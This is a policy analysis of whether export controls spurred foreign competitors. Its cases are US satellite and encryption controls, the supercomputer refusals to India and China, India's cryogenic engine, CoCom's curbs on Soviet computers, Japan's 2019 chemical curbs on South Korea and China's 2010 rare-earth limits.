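Hoffner argues that commentators have exaggerated the effect of ITAR-free satellites. He says the usual statistics stop too early, since the American share was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, before the reform. This is strong evidence against the claim that the lost share was gone for good, which William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, made to Satellite Today in 2011. As Hoffner accepts, the recovery does not show that the controls lost no sales, because the share might have been higher without them. The 69% also includes government satellites. Futron put the American share only just above 50% in 2011, so the recovery may have been less steady than Hoffner suggests.

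He objects to the baseline, arguing that ITAR had covered commercial satellites for all but three years between 1976 and 1999, and that buyers had ordered the satellites launched in 1996–98 while it still applied. This is only partly right, because some satellites moved to the Commerce Department in 1992, so some of the orders behind the 63% came under the looser rules. But if American firms held 63% of the market with many of their satellites under ITAR, ITAR status alone did not drive customers away. In the early 1990s customers had fewer good European alternatives, and Congress added new conditions in 1998. The order count for 1998 avoids the problem, because Commerce was in charge that year.

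Hoffner also blames the telecoms crash, in which Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and Teledesic cancelled its planned fleet. Those fleets were mostly American business, so their collapse hurt American builders more than European ones. It explains much of the difference between the 19-point fall in the US share of all communications satellites launched and the 10-point fall in its share of geostationary ones. It does not explain the whole decline, because a general slump would also have hurt non-American makers. Their revenue rose from about $3.9 billion a year in 1996–98 to $5.9 billion in 2002–06, while worldwide satellite-making revenue barely changed, averaging $10.4 billion a year in the first period and $10.2 billion in the second.

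Hoffner points out that the ITAR-free line had ended before the 2014 reform. It was also too small to have taken a fifth of the world market from American firms. But Arabsat and Telesat bought ordinary Astrium satellites, so the line's failure is poor evidence of how many orders were lost to licensing delays. Colin Paynter, a senior Astrium executive, told Satellite Today in 2011 that ITAR-free satellites were a niche and that his company saw no reason to avoid American parts. He also said that some customers might not invite American firms to bid because they feared the US government would refuse a licence.

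Hoffner's last objection is that Europe's satellite industry would have grown anyway, because its governments wanted the jobs, the technology and their own security. The Air Force Research Laboratory's data support this. American makers had introduced no new satellite bus, the basic model that a builder adapts for each customer, since the Boeing 702 in 1999, while European makers had introduced three in five years with direct government investment. American rocket makers' share of the international commercial market also fell, from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–06, which the laboratory attributed mainly to price. However, gradual improvement in European products does not easily explain the large swing in orders between 1998 and 2000.

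### Losses among satellite builders

The clearest losses for American prime contractors, the firms that sell complete satellites, were in China. These losses were foreseeable because the US government meant to keep American satellites off Chinese rockets. The controls also unintentionally led American builders to lose orders from friendly customers such as Telesat and Arabsat.

The known cases add up to at least a dozen satellites by 2006: more than six Chinese orders, two satellites for the Singapore company, two for Arabsat and one each for Telesat and Intelsat. American and European makers together won 22 geostationary orders in 1998 and 29 in 2000. At about 25 a year, a dozen satellites would be roughly 8% of six years' orders, or more if orders dropped after the crash. The $2.35 billion in reported losses is about 6% of world satellite-making revenue in 2003–06.

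Both numbers are crude, because some of those customers might have bought from Europe anyway, the reported losses include parts and services, and neither number counts customers who never approached an American firm. Still, they suggest that the controls reduced American builders' market share by between 5 and 10 percentage points. That would be a quarter to a half of the fall in revenue share, and at least half of the smaller fall in geostationary launches. The rest more likely came from the end of the low-orbit fleets, better European products and changes in government spending.

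### Losses among makers of parts

Complying with export controls cost component suppliers more, relative to their sales, than it cost prime contractors. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's survey, compliance in 2006 cost the lowest tier of suppliers 7.7% of their foreign sales, against 1.1% for prime contractors. Jeff Foust, an analyst at Futron, told Satellite Today that small subcontractors often had no licensing staff and may have given up on foreign sales altogether.

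Foreign builders could also replace a single part more easily than a whole American satellite. Citing frustration with the controls, the Canadian Space Agency withdrew from a $75 million satellite component contract with a subsidiary of the American firm Orbital Sciences and gave the work to an Italian firm. The Air Force Research Laboratory cites a report that a year-long ESA study of ITAR led to a redesign that replaced American components with French ones in the SED-26 star tracker, which works out a satellite's orientation from the stars. In the same survey, 44% of subcontractors said that ITAR-free products had affected them, compared with 31% of prime contractors.

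But suppliers did not lose their foreign customers in general. Foreign sales by the lowest tier rose from about $80 million in 2003 to $123 million in 2006, while ITAR was in force. According to ESA, European parts also became less common in European satellites until 2006, so European builders as a group were not yet avoiding foreign components. Paynter thought that avoiding American parts would lower quality.

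It is therefore easier to show how suppliers lost business than how much they lost. They probably lost most on parts that a European firm could copy at moderate cost, and their losses may have lasted longer than the prime contractors'. An airline or telecoms operator can choose an American satellite at its next tender, but a builder that has redesigned a satellite around a European part has little reason to pay for another redesign. One supplier told the Bureau of Industry and Security that European companies had asked local firms to develop equivalents of its products, and that those firms were now selling them in the United States.

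## Did controls on encryption, computers and rocket engines have the same effect?

The effects differed, mainly because some buyers already had more of the necessary skills and could still import more of the parts. American limits on encryption gave foreign software firms a selling point, but many would probably have grown without it. Delays in getting an American supercomputer led India to build its own from imported chips. After US sanctions stopped Russia from teaching India to make a rocket engine, India needed about two decades to fly its own. The Soviet Union copied Western computers for a generation and still fell behind.

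### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data with a key, a string of ones and zeros that an eavesdropper has to guess. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

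In the early 1990s the United States treated almost all encryption as military equipment under ITAR. The government argued that selling strong encryption abroad would harm national security and law enforcement. American firms could sell products of any strength at home, but they complained that making a separate, weaker version for export was impracticable. The rules loosened in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*:

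| Date | What American firms could generally export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | 40-bit keys, with 56-bit keys for some banks and American-owned subsidiaries |
| From late 1996 | 56-bit keys if the maker promised to develop key recovery within two years, and any length with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys to almost every country after a single review |
| January 2000 | Any length to non-government buyers in all but seven countries, after a review |

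Key recovery means that a third party keeps a spare key, which the police can obtain. The 1996 change moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which normally considers whether similar products are available abroad. The government exempted encryption from that test, so an American firm could not win a licence by showing that a foreign rival sold a similar product.

Government studies were already warning about such rivals. In January 1996, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that American software still dominated world markets. But they found that customers could not check how strong a product was, and sometimes bought a foreign one because it was labeled as stronger. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published its own study that year. According to Tech Monitor, it found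 that the controls were damaging the American information technology industry. The council recommended keeping the controls but allowing exports of the 56-bit standard and gradually relaxing the other limits.

The best-known evidence of foreign competition is a count by researchers at George Washington University and the American security company Network Associates. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries at the end of 1997. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. The count does not measure sales, and it rises with the effort put into searching. Only 167 products were confirmed to use ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits. These matter most for 1999, because American firms could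 by then export 56-bit products almost anywhere.

Foreign firms used the controls in their advertising. Data Fellows of Finland told customers that its products offered much more security than American ones under export restrictions, and JCP of Britain called the American export versions "crippled". Some also promised that their products had no back doors. Suspicion of American back doors had grown with the Clipper chip, a 1993 US plan for phone encryption in which the government would hold the keys, and with later US pressure for key recovery.

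The clearest case of a control creating a competitor is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994 that offered banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American web browsers provided. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, according to a committee advising the US president, whose report Hoffman and colleagues reproduce. Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue, but the control had given the company a way into a larger business that might otherwise have gone to an American firm. The same committee called the difference between American and foreign controls a serious factor in the security market, though not the only one.

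Most foreign expertise in encryption did not come from the controls. The cipher IDEA, which has a 128-bit key, was developed in Switzerland in 1990 and 1991. When the US government asked for designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and it chose a Belgian one in 2000. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the United States was not losing the technology, because many other countries already had the skills. Some American companies, including Sun, bought foreign encryption firms or teams and kept them abroad, where the stricter American rules did not apply.

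The first working foreign encryption products appeared before the controls became a major political issue. Volume production is hardly a useful measure for software, which a firm can copy without limit. It is easier to see whether foreign firms could compete without protection in encryption than in satellites, because American firms could sell strong encryption freely at home. By 1999 foreign companies were winning customers in the United States. Check Point of Israel earned 45% of its revenue there in the first quarter of that year, and Data Fellows listed NASA and the US Air Force as customers. However, Check Point mainly sold firewalls and Data Fellows also sold antivirus software, so their success owed much to products other than encryption.

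By the late 1990s a foreign bank could get strong encryption even if the United States refused to export it, and in January 2000 the U.S. government dropped most of its limits. It still required a review before sale and could examine sales to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 count and found 546 foreign products, very few of which had been on the earlier list. It attributed this turnover to the speed of change on the internet. American products made up 35% of the total, compared with 59% at the end of 1997, although the most widely used products were still American. If the controls had been the main reason for foreign products, relaxing them should have raised the American share. The two surveys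 used different methods, so the fall may be exaggerated, but it fits the view that foreign firms entered mainly because the knowledge and the demand had spread.

Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption. Their count cannot show that, because nobody knows how many people would have used strong encryption if American browsers had included it from the start. The weak export versions probably did leave many ordinary users with poor protection, which was useful to an intelligence agency, but they could do little to stop a determined buyer from getting strong encryption. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami puts the encryption controls in his least effective group because the United States controlled little of the supply and had little international support.

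### India's PARAM supercomputer

The United States only partly refused to sell India a supercomputer in the years before India built its own, PARAM. According to a minister quoted in *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), a record from the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, Washington agreed to sell the Cray XMP-14 and refused only the larger XMP-24. The two models used identical processors, and the minister said that the smaller one met India's needs. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019) gives the usual account, in which the United States refused to sell India a supercomputer and India built one. Kuvelkar works for the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), the state body that built PARAM.

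India decided in 1987 to build its own supercomputer. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, attributes the decision to delays in getting a Cray for weather forecasting and to a firm belief that Indian scientists could do the work. C-DAC opened in August 1988 with a three-year budget of 375 million rupees, about $12 million, and very little knowledge of the field. Other Indian laboratories began similar projects at about the same time. There is no sign of a large programme before the Cray negotiations, so the delay probably determined when India started, though India might have started a few years later anyway.

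C-DAC made the task easier by choosing a design that needed no exceptional chips. PARAM divided each calculation among many linked ordinary processors, whereas a Cray relied on a few very fast ones. C-DAC had a 64-processor prototype in 1990 and delivered a 256-processor machine in the summer of 1991, on time and within budget. Its theoretical peak was a billion calculations a second, but it reached only 100 to 200 million in real use. According to the India Environment Portal's *High tech competition*, the project cost 370 million rupees, at a time when one advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million.

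Everything in the PARAM except the chips was Indian. The first model used processors from the British company Inmos, and when these proved too weak, C-DAC turned to Intel's i860 in 1992. Later machines used processors based on designs by Sun, another American company. India no longer depended on an American supercomputer maker, but it still depended on foreign chip makers, whose products were sold worldwide.

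These chips are also a rival explanation for PARAM's success. By the 1990s anyone could build a fairly powerful computer from commercial processors, whether or not the US had refused to sell them one. In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) concluded that the export of some computers could not be controlled effectively. According to GAO (1998), they proposed a threshold of 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), below which they thought trying to control exports would cost too much, become steadily less effective and damage the credibility of export controls in general.

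A second dispute gave India more reason to avoid American machines. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered another Cray, for about $10 million. According to a trade newsletter's summary of a Washington Post report, reproduced in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993), American officials spent two years arguing about how to prevent the computer's use in nuclear weapons research. They proposed stationing Cray staff at the institute, the Indian government objected, and in December 1992 India withdrew.

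India had already dealt with such conditions. The weather service's Cray remained under direct American security until 1994, and Indian newspapers reported in 1992 that its guards had turned away scientists working on a combat aircraft and missiles. The safeguards on that machine seem to have worked as Washington intended, but they also made India less willing to accept a second machine on the same terms.

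By March 1993 PARAM had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, and typically sold for $350,000. A Cray official said that the US government had "essentially created competition for Cray". Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, replied that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. Cray had lost a sale and perhaps a market, but Milhollin cared about whether Indian weapons scientists had the best machine available, and PARAM was not the best.

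PARAM's later record suggests it never became a full replacement. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that C-DAC had sold 30 machines by October 1996, four of them abroad. That was respectable for a developing country's first supercomputer, but only about six a year. The United States had by then relaxed its restrictions, and Cray was again seeking customers in India. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computer, was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed work, and the weather service reportedly wanted a newer one.

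PARAM's weakness was software. On paper the latest model was ten times as powerful as Cray's J-90, but users had to adapt their programs to it. Lokesh Bhasin, who had helped move a weather program from the Cray to PARAM and had since joined the company selling Crays, said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. V. P. Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, answered that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met its targets. Both had an interest in the argument, but the purchasing plans of India's laboratories support Bhasin. By the mid-1990s Washington had lost its leverage over ordinary scientific computing in India but kept some over the most demanding work.

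### China's Sunway TaihuLight

China's response to a refusal in 2015 looks far quicker than India's because most of the work came before the refusal. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, saying it believed their machines were being used for nuclear weapons work. One was the National University of Defense Technology, which had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. Tianhe-2 used Intel processors, and Intel could not get a licence to supply more for an upgrade. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking. It used 40,960 processors designed in China and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test.

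Sixteen months is too short to design a new processor, manufacture it in large numbers and build the world's fastest computer around it. TaihuLight also came from a different organisation, which had already put an earlier Chinese processor into a supercomputer in Jinan in 2011. The first working product therefore came four years before the refusal. China had been funding domestic processors since the early 2000s, partly because it expected that foreign suppliers might one day cut it off. Earlier American restrictions may have encouraged that policy, but the 2015 decision could at most have sped up the last stage.

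The refusal had a more direct effect on Tianhe-2, delaying its upgrade by perhaps two years, to around the end of 2017. Its builders replaced the missing Intel parts with their own accelerator chip. They had announced the chip in July 2015, only months after the refusal, so they had probably begun designing it earlier. Intel lost the sale of new accelerators for the machine, but the upgraded version kept Intel's main processors.

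TaihuLight used over 40,000 processors, so by 2016 its processor had reached volume production for the machine's own purposes. This does not show that the processor could compete without protection, because the state paid for the computer and the processor never had to win customers from Intel in an open market. Despite its headline speed, TaihuLight scored below the older Tianhe-2 on a second test, which depends more on moving data in and out of memory. The United States also still had leverage. In April 2021 the Commerce Department put several Chinese processor designers and the centre that runs TaihuLight on the Entity List, which mattered because at least one of the designers relied on TSMC to make its chips.

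### India's cryogenic rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both of which must be kept extremely cold. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, so it can lift heavy communications satellites towards geostationary orbit. India wanted one for its own rocket, and in January 1991 its space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy engines and the know-how to make them from the Russian organisation Glavkosmos.

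In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations. It argued that the sale broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to restrict exports that could help others build missiles. Indian officials suspected a commercial motive, because cryogenic engines are poorly suited to weapons. Their propellants boil away, so crews must load them shortly before launch. In 1993 Russia gave up the transfer of know-how and agreed to supply finished rocket stages instead.

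India began its own engine project in 1994. Its GSLV rocket flew with a Russian cryogenic stage in April 2001, and the first flight with an Indian one failed in April 2010. On 5 January 2014 a GSLV with an Indian cryogenic stage put a satellite into orbit, about 20 years after the project began and nearly 22 years after the sanctions.

India already wanted to make the engine before the sanctions, since the 1991 contract included the know-how. The sanctions cut off Russian help that might have given India its own engine years earlier, so in this case the control probably slowed domestic production. The finished Russian stages also reduced the urgency, because India could launch satellites while its engineers worked. The engineering was hard enough to explain much of the delay. Pumps have to push liquid hydrogen at about minus 253°C through the engine at high speed, and ground tests cannot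 reproduce every condition of flight.

Goswami counts India among the countries that can turn denial into a long-term advantage. The engine supports his claim if "long-term" means decades. After 2014 the GSLV flew only about once a year, mostly for the Indian government, so volume production was modest. In 2022 and 2023, a larger Indian rocket with a newer cryogenic engine launched 72 satellites for the British operator OneWeb, which had lost its Russian launches after the invasion of Ukraine and had few other rockets to choose from. The supplier countries lost their leverage over Indian launches of this size in 2014.

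### Soviet computers under CoCom

The Soviet bloc made the largest attempt at substitution, and it was the least successful. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan ran CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, software and telecommunications equipment. CoCom had no treaty and relied on each government to enforce the lists.

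The Soviet Union had a working computer of its own by the early 1950s, soon after the embargo began. In the late 1960s its government decided to stop relying on its own designs for general-purpose machines and copy the IBM System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. Copies were expected to run the large body of software already written for IBM's machines. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced a successor. Soviet and allied factories then made them in quantity, but each new model had to wait until engineers had obtained an American machine and worked out how to reproduce it.

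Many scholars blame the growing gap mainly on the Soviet economy. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on CoCom's lessons for today's controls, argues that the Soviet Union obtained many key technologies through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries but could not absorb them or spread them through its economy.

Soviet planners judged a factory by how much it produced, so a manager who stopped the line to introduce a new model risked missing the target. Customers could rarely switch to a better supplier, and a firm that invented something useful gained little by selling it widely. In the United States, commercial buyers paid for much of the progress in chips and computers, and the armed forces could draw on the results. The Soviet armed forces had no comparable civilian industry.

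There is also evidence that the embargo mattered. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats his study of Soviet purchases of Western technology as authoritative. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, but the CIA gave him some indirect support soon afterwards, when it found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of chips. This suggests that a better-enforced embargo would have held them back more.

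In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the advanced milling machines to make them, in violation of CoCom's rules. Soviet industry absorbed this technology well, perhaps because the navy had first claim on skilled workers and materials. It probably had the most trouble absorbing foreign technology for goods that needed millions of competent users and many reliable suppliers, such as computers.

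The two explanations also overlap. A smuggled computer comes without training, spare parts or help from its maker, so the embargo made foreign technology harder to absorb. American officials came to see this as the point of the controls. The Bucy Report of 1976, written for the Defense Department, argued for controlling the know-how to design and manufacture products more than the products themselves. It even called for limits on ordinary commercial computers, arguing that using them would prepare Soviet society to develop advanced technology.

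Given these arguments, no one can say precisely how much of the gap the embargo caused. The CIA put the gap at eight to nine years for chips in 1986. The Soviet economy was probably the larger cause, because the country also lagged in many civilian goods that CoCom did not restrict. Soviet computers reached volume production in the 1970s but never became competitive without protection. When the Soviet Union collapsed and its markets opened in the early 1990s, buyers turned to imported personal computers, and most of the domestic computer industry disappeared.

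## What happened when Japan and China restricted single inputs?

After Japan tightened its export rules in 2019, its share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from over 40% to 9% within a year. Korean firms kept buying most of their photoresist, another restricted chemical, from Japan. When China limited exports of rare earths in 2010, manufacturers elsewhere found ways to use less of them, but new mines and refineries were slow to open. In both disputes the buyers already made the finished products and lacked only one ingredient, so they had far less to replace than the Soviet computer industry did.

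### The three chemicals

From 4 July 2019, Japanese exporters needed an individual licence for each contract to sell hydrogen fluoride, photoresist or fluorinated polyimide to a Korean buyer. One bulk licence could previously cover many shipments. Chip factories use hydrogen fluoride to etch away unwanted material and clean silicon discs. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that takes the image of the circuit during lithography, and fluorinated polyimide is a plastic for flexible displays. Exporters also had to report the end user and the product's specifications. According to Baker McKenzie (2019), the rule also covered related technology, and applications went to the trade ministry's Security Export Licensing Division instead of a local office.

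The ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the goods. News media mostly described the measure as retaliation for 2018 court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to pay compensation for forced labour during the Second World War. Xinhua's *Japan allows 1st export of chemical to S Korea* (2019) reported that Japan's trade minister announced the first permit on 8 August and denied that he had imposed a ban.

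In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of preferred trading partners, which let Japan demand licences for many other goods. Haggard and Kim count 4,898 such items in *Disrupting Supply Chains*. For 707 of them, Japan supplied more than half of South Korea's imports, and for 82 it supplied all of them. Japan had not used this power by early 2020, but the South Korean government had already begun to spend heavily on domestic suppliers.

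### What happened to trade

Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimated how much trade the new rules stopped. They compared Japan's exports of each restricted chemical to South Korea with its exports of the same chemical to other countries, and with its exports of related chemicals. This removes the effect of events that hit all trade in a chemical or all Korean imports, such as the pandemic. To see whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times as if Japan had restricted some other product or destination.

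Exports of hydrogen fluoride in July to September 2019 fell to an estimated 3% of the level they would otherwise have reached (a change of −3.44 in natural logarithms). In an earlier version of the study, Makioka and Zhang (2023) put the average fall up to May 2021 at 87.9%, so sales had recovered only a little. The method probably exaggerates the fall slightly, because Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States, which are part of the comparison, nearly doubled, but this distortion is far too small to explain a drop of this size.

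The study found no comparable fall for photoresist or fluorinated polyimide. Japan had restricted only some grades of each. For photoresist, these were mainly the grades for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight, so even a complete halt in their shipments would barely have changed the quantity traded.

Korean buyers still looked for other sources of EUV photoresist. The value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold in the first quarter of the controls. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that Korean firms had switched to expensive EUV grades. According to press reports, Samsung got round Japan's licensing system by buying from RMQC, a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the Belgian research centre IMEC.

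South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, while shipments from the United States and Taiwan jumped. Some of the American shipments may have been Japanese acid rerouted through the United States, since Japan's exports to the United States rose at the same time. Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China also rose sharply. Makioka and Zhang think Samsung and SK Hynix may have moved some production to their Chinese factories, where the new rule did not apply. China's drive to build chip factories could also explain part of that rise.

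The controls seem to have done little immediate damage to Korean chipmakers. In a September 2019 survey of 1,051 Korean manufacturers, 60% of the semiconductor firms expected production problems at their subcontractors. But Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in the sector's profitability between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019.

### Japan's share of Korean imports

Published figures for Japan's share differ because they cover different periods and products. The table combines data from Makioka and Zhang with figures from Daum News' *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board* (2021) and Asia Economy's *Semiconductor Industry Breathes Easier as Japan Lifts Export Restrictions* (2023).

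| Source | Period | Hydrogen fluoride | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makioka and Zhang | 2018 | 32.0% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Daum News | July 2018–June 2019 | 42.9% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Asia Economy | 2019 | 32.2% | 88.3% | 42.9% |
| Daum News | July 2019–June 2020 | 9.0% | 86.8% | 92.4% |
| Daum News | July 2020–May 2021 | 14.0% | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Asia Economy | 2022 | 7.7% | 77.4% | 33.3% |

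For hydrogen fluoride, the 2019 figure of 32.2% combines six months of normal trade with six months of controls. Japan's share was 42.9% in the year just before the controls, so its fall to 7.7% was steeper than the drop between the two calendar-year figures. Across the photoresist series, Japan's share fell by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points. Those figures mostly cover grades that Japan never restricted, so they are little evidence of what happened to EUV photoresist.

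The starting figures for Japan's share of fluorinated polyimide, 21%, 42.9% and 93%, are too far apart to be for the same product. Makioka and Zhang used a broad international customs code, and only some of the goods under it were subject to export controls. The 93% figure is probably for a narrower category, in which Japan's share did not fall.

Import shares also leave out what Korean factories make for Korean customers, so the value of imports shows Japan's lost sales more directly. According to Asia Economy, South Korea bought $8.3 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride for chipmaking in 2022, 87.6% less than in 2018.

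Some of the trade came back for a time. Jeong's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* (2022) cites figures from the Japanese newspaper Nihon Keizai, which described Korean localisation as stagnant. Hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan were 86% lower in 2020 than in 2018, then rose by 34% in 2021 and by 30%, year on year, in the first four months of 2022. These rises were from a low base. If 2018 imports were 100, those of 2020 were 14 and those of 2021 about 19. Asia Economy's figure for all of 2022 works out at about 12, so either imports dropped steeply after April or the two reports used different product codes. In both series, Japan had lost about four-fifths or more of its 2018 sales.

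### Why hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace

The Japanese government was slowest to license hydrogen fluoride, which it treats as a material related to chemical weapons. According to Haggard and Kim, it blocked liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months, until mid-November 2019. It approved the first exports of photoresist in August and of fluorinated polyimide in September, and in December it resumed bulk licences for some photoresist sales. Korean firms therefore had to replace hydrogen fluoride at once, but they only had to prepare for a possible longer interruption in supplies of the other two materials.

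South Korea also had more hydrogen fluoride available from outside Japan, as China already supplied 63% of its imports by value in 2018. But the customs code does not separate ultra-pure acid for chipmaking from ordinary grades, so that share overstates how easily Chinese acid could replace Japanese acid.

Several Korean companies already knew how to make the restricted materials. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, studied listed Korean firms and found that those able to make the materials expanded their production capacity after the controls but did not increase their research spending. Their sales rose. Makioka and Zhang found a similar pattern at four large Korean chemical makers, whose investment roughly tripled from 2019 to 2020.

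The main technical obstacle was purity, because traces of other substances can ruin a chip. On 2 January 2020 the Korean government announced that the chemical maker Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking. Haggard and Kim give its purity as "12-nine", meaning at most one part of impurity in a trillion. The trade minister prematurely declared that South Korea no longer depended on Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Samsung did not announce until September 2020 that it had begun to use Korean hydrogen fluoride, and then only in part of its process.

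A chip factory tests a new material before relying on it, because a bad batch can spoil thousands of chips. The eight months between the two announcements give a rough idea of how long approval can take, though Soulbrain was also building up production and Samsung may have started its tests earlier. The Korean government's extra budget of August 2019 gave 28 billion won to reliability tests and 32 billion to evaluating materials for mass production, as well as 65 billion to developing technology.

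Photoresist took much longer. South Korea made none of the restricted kind before 2019, and the Korean firm Dongjin Semichem achieved mass production only at the end of 2022, according to Asia Economy. Foreign companies filled part of the gap by investing in South Korea. The American chemical firm DuPont announced a $28 million photoresist plant there in January 2020, and Japanese companies also invested. Sales by the Korean subsidiaries of four Japanese chemical makers were 56% higher in 2019–21 than in 2016–18, while their parent companies' sales declined. The control led these firms to move production out of Japan, but they did not lose all of the business to Korean rivals.

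The new sources cost more. Jeong In-gyo, an economist at Inha University in South Korea, told Asia Economy that Korean buyers had been paying 110 or 120 won for goods they could have imported for 100. Firms may accept that premium as insurance, but it suggests that some of the substitutes could not yet compete without protection. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, so only purchases after that date can show whether Korean chipmakers still prefer Korean acid when they can choose freely.

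South Korea's dependence on Japan for other chipmaking goods did not shrink in the same way. Its imports of Japanese chipmaking equipment rose 44% in 2021, to $6.3 billion. Japan's share of all the materials and components South Korea imported fell from 28.0% in 2003 to 16.0% in 2020. Korean officials pointed to this decline, but most of it came before the dispute.

### China's rare-earth limits of 2010

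Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic, optical and chemical properties. Manufacturers use small amounts of them in motors, wind turbines, lasers and catalysts. Most are not especially scarce, but they occur mixed together in ores and are difficult to separate. In 2009 China mined 98% of the world's output. Mines and processing plants elsewhere had closed, partly because Chinese producers had lower labour costs and faced looser environmental rules.

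In July 2010 China cut its export quota for rare earths for the second half of the year by 72%, officially to combat illegal mining and pollution. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near disputed islands, and reports soon followed that China had stopped rare earth shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the metal, and peaked in 2011. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China in 2014. China removed the quotas in 2015.

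Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied what happened to industries that use rare earths. They estimated how much of five common rare earths each manufacturing industry needs, including what its suppliers use. They then multiplied each amount by a score from 0 to 100 for how hard the metal is to replace, and added up the results to measure the industry's exposure. For example, if two industries each need $2 of a rare earth per $1,000 of output, but the first industry's metal scores 90 and the second's scores 40, the first industry is more than twice as exposed.

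They compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010, using data from 2002 to 2018 and three measures:

- **Patents.** They searched patents worldwide for rare-earth terms and had a language model select those for using the metals more efficiently or replacing them. Outside China, an industry with exposure one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between industries) had 7.4% more such patents after 2010.
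- **Exports.** The same difference in exposure went with export growth 0.35 percentage points a year higher, which adds up to about 3% over nine years. The effect was strongest in Japan and Europe, and in the United States it was too small to distinguish from zero.
- **Productivity.** More exposed industries outside China also improved their productivity faster than less exposed ones. In Japan the gain was 0.5 percentage points a year, according to the team's own summary, *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*.

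China's own rare-earth users did not gain in the same way, although they could still buy the metals cheaply. Their patents and exports showed no clear change, and their productivity grew more slowly than that of less exposed Chinese industries.

Growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines could also have increased patenting in these industries. To limit this problem, the researchers controlled for each industry's total patenting, subsidies and growth in its main export markets. They also point out that the surge in patents on rare-earth technologies faded after 2015, when China lifted its limits, while demand for green technology did not. The limits are therefore a likely cause, though the study cannot fully separate their effect from that of demand.

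The study also compares industries only with one another, so it does not show that rare-earth users gained from the limits overall. Its economic model implies that countries outside China lost slightly.

### How a price rise can spur invention

In the model, firms combine rare earths with labour, and inventors work on whichever input firms spend more on, because a larger market brings more profit. Whether a higher price for rare earths raises spending on them relative to labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily firms can switch between the two. Before any new inventions, this relative spending is proportional to the relative price raised to the power 1 − ε. If ε is below 1, firms cannot cut their use of rare earths much, so they spend relatively more on them when the price rises.

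Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution, ε, is 0.77 for transport equipment and 1.39 for textiles. If the relative price of rare earths triples, relative spending on them rises by about 29% in transport equipment (3^0.23) and falls by about 35% in textiles (3^−0.39). Inventors therefore have a stronger reason to help transport equipment makers save rare earths, and a weaker reason to help textile firms do so. Once developed, the new methods can offset part or all of the higher cost.

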